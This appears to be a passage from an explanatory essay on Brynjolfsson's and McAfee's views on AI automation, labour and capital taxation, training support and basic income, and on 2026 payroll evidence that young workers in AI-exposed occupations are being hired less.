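Brynjolfsson values automation for raising output and taking over dull and dangerous work, and he does not want to stop it or slow technology down. He objects to incentives that push people to automate when augmentation would be worth more. His first remedy is to tax income from labour and capital more equally. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages but 20 percent on long-term capital gains. Owners could also defer the tax on their gains, or escape it altogether by leaving the assets to their heirs.

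Brynjolfsson would go further and favour wages, for instance by enlarging the EITC, because widely shared prosperity benefits everyone. But a larger EITC, like any wage supplement, would help only people whom employers still want to hire.

The third remedy is support for training. Brynjolfsson estimates that companies may need to spend nine dollars on skills and other intangible human capital for every dollar they spend on machine learning. Companies hesitate to pay for training because a trained worker can leave for a competitor, and workers often cannot afford it themselves, so he wants the government to provide or subsidise it. The Congressional Research Service estimates that companies' investment in their workers' skills is taxed at the same 1.8 percent rate as their investment in software, so tax deductions are not the obstacle.

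Brynjolfsson wants researchers to replace the Turing Test with benchmarks for things that no person could do alone. He and Andreas Haupt developed this idea in a 2025 paper on "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. *UpBench* (2025), which proposes a way to test AI agents on real paid work, cites their paper as a reason to measure both what AI can do alone and how well it helps people.

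### When automating one job helps another worker

A single technology can replace one person and help another, which complicates any policy that favours augmentation. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) make this the main point of *The Turing Transformation*, their reply to Brynjolfsson. In their model a job has two tasks, and output equals whichever task the company completes less of. Few workers have the skill for the first task, but anyone can do the second.

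Suppose a third of workers are skilled, and one of them can produce $100 of output by spending an hour on each task. Splitting the tasks between different workers would waste a quarter of the output, so companies hire only skilled workers and pay them between $60 and $100. Everyone else earns $60 for two hours of self-employment.

Now an AI system takes over the skilled task, at a cost of 40 cents per dollar of output. Any worker can then spend both hours on the other task, which would produce $200. Splitting the job reduces this to $150, and the AI costs $60, leaving $90. In general, if β is the share lost by splitting the job and c is the AI's cost per dollar of output, each worker produces 2(1 − β)(1 − c) times as much as a skilled worker did before. Here that is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.9.

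If companies compete for workers until wages reach $90, two thirds of workers gain $30 each, while a skilled worker who used to earn $100 loses $10. In this case, automation raises total pay and reduces inequality, an outcome Agrawal and colleagues call a "Turing Transformation".

London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. Phone maps made that skill nearly worthless, but let almost anyone with a car drive for Uber. In the United States, the number of taxi and chauffeur drivers rose by about 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, according to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, while their earnings fell relative to the average. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues also found that when an AI system suggested answers to staff at a call centre, the newest and least productive workers gained most. But Agrawal and colleagues argue that computers and the internet gave people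 new abilities and still increased inequality, because educated workers could make better use of them.

Their model deals more with wages than with power. It leaves out how companies and workers bargain, and they admit that the owners of AI might capture the gains. In the example, an owner without competitors could raise the price of the AI from $60 to $90. Each worker would then keep $60, the same as in self-employment.

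In the model, a machine can also weaken workers without anyone using it. If every worker were skilled, the AI would reduce output per worker from $100 to $90, so companies would be better off without it. But a company could still threaten to use it with a worker paid $60, which would leave $30 of profit. A worker who had been earning $100 would have to accept $70 to leave the company the same profit, which is the loss of bargaining power that Brynjolfsson describes.

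The benefit to other workers also lasts only while the second task needs a person. Mapping apps replaced a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets, and driverless cars are now replacing the driving.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson accept that technologies that spread scarce skills have winners and losers. They count only technologies that create new tasks for people as clearly good for workers. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects that education also spreads scarce skills, and nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers. He doubts that anyone can reliably predict which kind a new technology will be.

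Brynjolfsson had largely anticipated this problem. In a note to the essay, he concedes that it can be hard to tell whether a technology replaces labour or makes it more valuable. He therefore prefers broad tax and training incentives to requiring or banning particular technologies. Like a carbon tax, they would leave companies to find the best response. Katz similarly objected to a special tax on automation because a tax office would struggle to tell which software replaces workers, and he suggested wage subsidies instead. The criticism is a stronger objection to Brynjolfsson's proposal for new benchmarks, because a system that matches the best human experts might do more for ordinary workers than one with abilities no human has.

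### What machines could not do in 2022

Brynjolfsson reassured readers that automating a whole job was "brutally difficult". AI might read mammograms better than a radiologist, but the job had 26 other tasks, such as comforting patients and coordinating their care. In a draft from January 2022, he wrote that AI "cannot do" those tasks, but in the version published that spring he wrote that it is "not very good" at them. Language models can now hold a long conversation with a worried patient and draft a care plan.

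He also cited his own study of 950 occupations, which found none in which machine learning could do every task. The study dates from 2018, before AI systems could write well, program or carry out long projects on a computer, so it is no longer good evidence about office work. He claimed that machines can more easily surpass people at new tasks than match them at everyday ones. That claim is also out of date for writing and programming, but it has held up better for physical skills such as comforting a baby or picking the ripest blueberry from a bush.

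These changes make the warning about bargaining power more urgent, but they weaken the case for augmentation as a way out. Brynjolfsson expects new goods and services to create new work for people, as they have since 1940. They created that work because machines could not do the new tasks. If AI can learn a new task as soon as someone invents it, new products could make an economy much richer without giving workers bargaining power.

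## How have their views changed as AI has advanced?

In 2017 both men thought a world with too little work for people was still a long way off. McAfee told an audience at MIT that May that the economy was "nowhere near peak employment" and that "thinking of a post-work world is incredibly premature". Brynjolfsson thought it was decades away because there was "no shortage of work that only people can do", though he said people would have to retrain. Darrow (2017), in *Automation, Robots, and Job Losses Could Make Universal Income a Reality*, also quoted Ryan Gariepy, co-founder of the automated-vehicle company OTTO Motors, who disagreed. Gariepy expected 90 percent of truck-driving jobs to disappear within a generation and doubted that the drivers could afford to go back to school.

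McAfee's remark was about timing, not an objection to basic income as such. It fits the 2014 book, in which he and Brynjolfsson said that a UBI might one day be necessary but was not their first choice.

### Brynjolfsson and Santens on the radio

In September 2023, six months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Brynjolfsson discussed basic income on WBUR's *Is the rise of AI the best argument for universal basic income?* with Scott Santens, who runs a foundation that campaigns for it. Brynjolfsson expected more disruption to jobs and skills in the coming decade than in the past few. If AI kept improving at the same pace, he said, machines would be able to do much of what college-educated people do. But he also said "this is not mass unemployment ahead of us". Close to 90 percent of Americans were farmers a couple of hundred years ago and about 2 percent are now, and other jobs replaced farming.

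The host, Meghna Chakrabarti, pointed out that farming declined over two centuries, whereas Brynjolfsson was talking about ten years. He agreed that AI would be much more disruptive, and predicted shortages of workers in other kinds of jobs. His reply only partly answers her, because the history of farming shows new work appearing over generations, which is little help to a 50-year-old who loses a job and has to find another within the year.

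Santens wants a UBI paid as a dividend on productivity growth. He said wages stopped keeping up with productivity in the 1970s, and cited an estimate that about $50 trillion had since gone to the top instead of to the bottom 90 percent. In his view, everyone helped train AI, so everyone should get a share of what it produces. He wants "a rising floor tied to productivity growth" rather than emergency relief for people who lose their jobs. People would already have the payment when trouble came, and it would let them turn down bad jobs, start a business or care for relatives.

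He did not say how large the floor should be. A guarantee of $12,000 that rose with productivity at 2 percent a year would reach about $14,600 after ten years. If wages did not grow over that time, taxes on them could not keep up with it. A legislature could also end the link to productivity at any time.

As evidence that an income floor helps people work, Santens said that recipients in a pilot in Stockton, California, were twice as likely to find full-time jobs. The following year, Vivalt and colleagues reported that recipients in a larger trial in Texas and Illinois were less likely to have a job.

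Brynjolfsson agreed with Santens that no economic law guarantees everyone a share of the gains, but he never said whether he supported a UBI. When Chakrabarti asked him whether something had to be done, he replied that "we need to rethink our policies a bit" and returned to discussing AI that helps people do their jobs. His instinct "for now" was to keep people in the workforce, because health care, child care and the environment had plenty of work that only people could do. The one policy he explained was taxing labour and capital more equally. Nobody on the program mentioned a negative income tax.

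The program also interviewed LaShell Thompson, a mother of four who was receiving $500 a month from the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. She thought a computer could do her old job of taking calls for a charity and connecting people with services. She liked the idea of a UBI because it would give her something to fall back on. Brynjolfsson answered with his call-centre study, in which AI suggestions made operators less likely to quit and up to 35 percent more productive. Such a tool would suit the domestic violence hotline where Thompson now works, since callers there sometimes wait 20 minutes. An organisation that already answers all its calls could use the same tool to employ fewer people.

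### Fewer first jobs

Brynjolfsson has since looked for these effects in payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates a study first released in August 2025. It uses data from ADP, a payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of companies. The researchers sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

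| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

For every 100 young people who worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 89. If their numbers had grown as fast as in the less exposed occupations, there would be 110. The shortfall is 21 out of 110, or 19 percent. The same calculation gave 15 percent with data up to July 2025, so the gap has grown by about 4 points in a year. The headline figures in earlier editions, 13 and then 16 percent, aren't comparable because they came from a different method, which adjusts for changes in each company's overall hiring.

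The authors find no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before, but companies hired fewer of them. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed and other occupations, although the data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs. So far, these findings give little support to the idea that AI has weakened the bargaining position of people who already have jobs, and fit better with employers needing fewer newcomers.

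The study also tests the distinction Brynjolfsson drew in 2022. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes data on whether people use Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. The study classes the first kind of use as automating and the second as complementary. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in an occupation with one standard deviation more automating use. The effect was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and faded after that. One standard deviation more complementary use went with about 2 points more growth for workers aged 41 to 49, and slightly less for those over 50.

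Complementary use of AI made no measurable difference for the youngest workers. At least for people starting out, the evidence is therefore stronger for Brynjolfsson's claim that automation eliminates jobs than for his hope that augmentation creates them. However, the Claude data mostly describe existing tasks and barely capture the new products and new kinds of work that he expects to bring the largest benefits.

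The authors suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and worse at tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. Employment of young people did grow more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, but this pattern disappears once the authors account for how many workers have degrees.

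### Other explanations for the gap

"AI is not the whole story, but it's part of the story," Brynjolfsson told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Some economists think the fall in hiring is explained by interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that young people's employment fell by 17.9 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, and by 17.8 points after adjusting for interest rates. Their measure of interest-rate sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. Leaving out technology companies or computer occupations changes the results little.

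Remote work is harder to dismiss. Many exposed jobs can be done from home, and remote work may make companies less willing to take on beginners, who learn from sitting near experienced colleagues. In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only slightly, to about 15 points. The economists Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much more.

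Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the biggest difference, cutting the gap from 18 points to 9. In a sample that starts in 2021, it cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. The authors suggest two explanations. AI may hurt graduates because it can do what they learned at college, in which case the adjustment hides part of AI's effect. Or something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

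The pandemic distorted the starting point as well. Employment of young people in exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to other occupations between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. The remaining 17 came after November 2022, when relative employment was already back to normal, so the end of the pandemic boom cannot explain them.

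Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points, which could be chance, in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large national household survey. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ for education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey accounts for some of the difference. Some young people may also have found work at small or new companies, which ADP's sample largely misses.

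In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. They add that the estimates that adjust for each company's hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The results are good evidence that young people are having trouble entering AI-exposed white-collar jobs at the companies in the sample, but weaker evidence of what is happening to young Americans as a whole.

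Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, was more reassuring in SIEPR's *AI’s on the job* (2026), a report on a Stanford conference. She said that unemployment was rising much more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI than elsewhere. This does not contradict the payroll results, because official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so graduates who have never had a job do not count towards any occupation.

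### "We Must Act Now"

Brynjolfsson's sense of urgency has grown more than his fear of unemployment. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg (*‘It’s not going away’*, 2026) that he expected the change from AI to be "bigger and 10 times faster" than the Industrial Revolution. On July 13 he and three others, including Ajay Agrawal, published the statement "We Must Act Now". Agrawal had earlier disagreed with "The Turing Trap", arguing that automating a skill can help people who lack it. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (*We Must Act Now*, 2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed the statement, including sixteen Nobel laureates.

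The statement, only a few sentences long, warns that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. It lists large-scale job displacement among the risks and much higher living standards among the opportunities. It calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI in a direction that complements people. It names no tax and does not mention a basic income, a negative income tax or any other way of giving people money.

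That vagueness helped attract signatures from both left and right, as Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* noted. It also drew criticism from John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, who objected that policymakers were being told to act before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, argued that AI has to change direction if it is to complement people, because the current pursuit of artificial general intelligence amounts to a plan to displace them from meaningful work.

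Cochrane's objection is strong against having officials pick technologies, but weaker against taxing labour and capital equally, as Brynjolfsson recommends. The statement is compatible with both policies.

A month later the Washington Post reported that Brynjolfsson considered an AI "job apocalypse", in the newspaper's phrase, unlikely. In extracts from the interview in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, he said there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction". He predicted that by 2030 AI would be enormously more capable, productivity would grow faster, and unemployment would be "somewhere in its historical range". He also repeated that "we must act now" and said that companies were closing off entry to people at the start of their careers.

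These positions are compatible. The statement describes what AI could do over ten years, while the forecast covers the next four. A national unemployment rate can also look normal while one group does badly. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a large fall in their employment hardly changes the total. People who give up looking for work drop out of the official rate, and someone who loses a good job and takes a worse one still counts as employed.

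Brynjolfsson's other remarks in 2026 suggest that unemployment is not his main concern. In an interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, he was optimistic about productivity but worried about inequality and the centralisation of power. He said call centre managers had told him they no longer needed to hire as many of their most skilled workers, because AI that had learned from those workers had brought the less skilled nearly up to their level. This is the loss of bargaining power that he predicted in 2022, and it could happen without anybody becoming unemployed. He advised companies to pay people for the value their knowledge creates elsewhere in the organisation. He called the managers short-sighted, but a company has less reason to pay for knowledge it already has.

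The forecast is loose, because the historical range of American unemployment includes the 10 percent of late 2009. In the published extracts, Brynjolfsson does not say whether the forecast depends on companies and governments choosing AI that complements people. If it does, it describes what happens if they take his advice. Otherwise, the case for acting now has to rest on inequality, power and the prospects of young people.

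### McAfee on apprenticeship

McAfee raised a similar concern about beginners from the employer's side. In an interview with Harvard Business Review in the spring of 2026, he asked how people were supposed to learn a difficult job if not by helping someone who is good at it "with the routine stuff". When companies automate routine work too quickly, he said, "we lose that apprenticeship ladder". Fore (2026), in *MIT AI expert warns automating Gen Z entry-level jobs could backfire*, reported these remarks and McAfee's view that companies that stop hiring young people also lose their most enthusiastic users of AI. McAfee co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses measure the return on their AI spending.

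He presents this as a mistake that companies will regret. But it may be sensible for each company, since beginners can leave once trained. Brynjolfsson told McKinsey that the shortage of future managers is partly a collective-action problem, and repeated his call for public support for training. Some large employers are still hiring beginners. Fore reports that IBM planned to triple its entry-level recruitment and that Salesforce was taking on 1,000 graduates and interns.

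Fore also cites Goldman Sachs research that found that, in the ten years after losing a job, young graduates lose about half as much in earnings as other displaced workers. But those graduates had already started their careers, and the payroll data suggest a shortage of first jobs.

It is unclear whether McAfee signed "We Must Act Now". Ethier (2026), in *Dozens Of B-School Profs Warn*, counted 40 business-school professors among the first signatories and named four from MIT's Sloan School of Management. McAfee was not one of the four, but he is a research scientist, so a count of professors would have left him out. He may also have signed later, since the list grew to nearly 2,000 names within days.

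### Basic income or a negative income tax?

Brynjolfsson neither endorsed nor rejected a UBI in the 2023 discussion. In his 2026 interviews he asks for training, better economic data, AI that complements workers and a tax system that stops favouring machines. He does not mention a UBI or repeat the 2014 call for a negative income tax, though he may still support it.

In his published remarks from 2026, McAfee discusses hiring and training but mentions neither a UBI nor a negative income tax, so they don't show whether he still prefers the latter. In 2017 he called a post-work world a premature concern, but that doesn't show which policy he would choose if it arrived.
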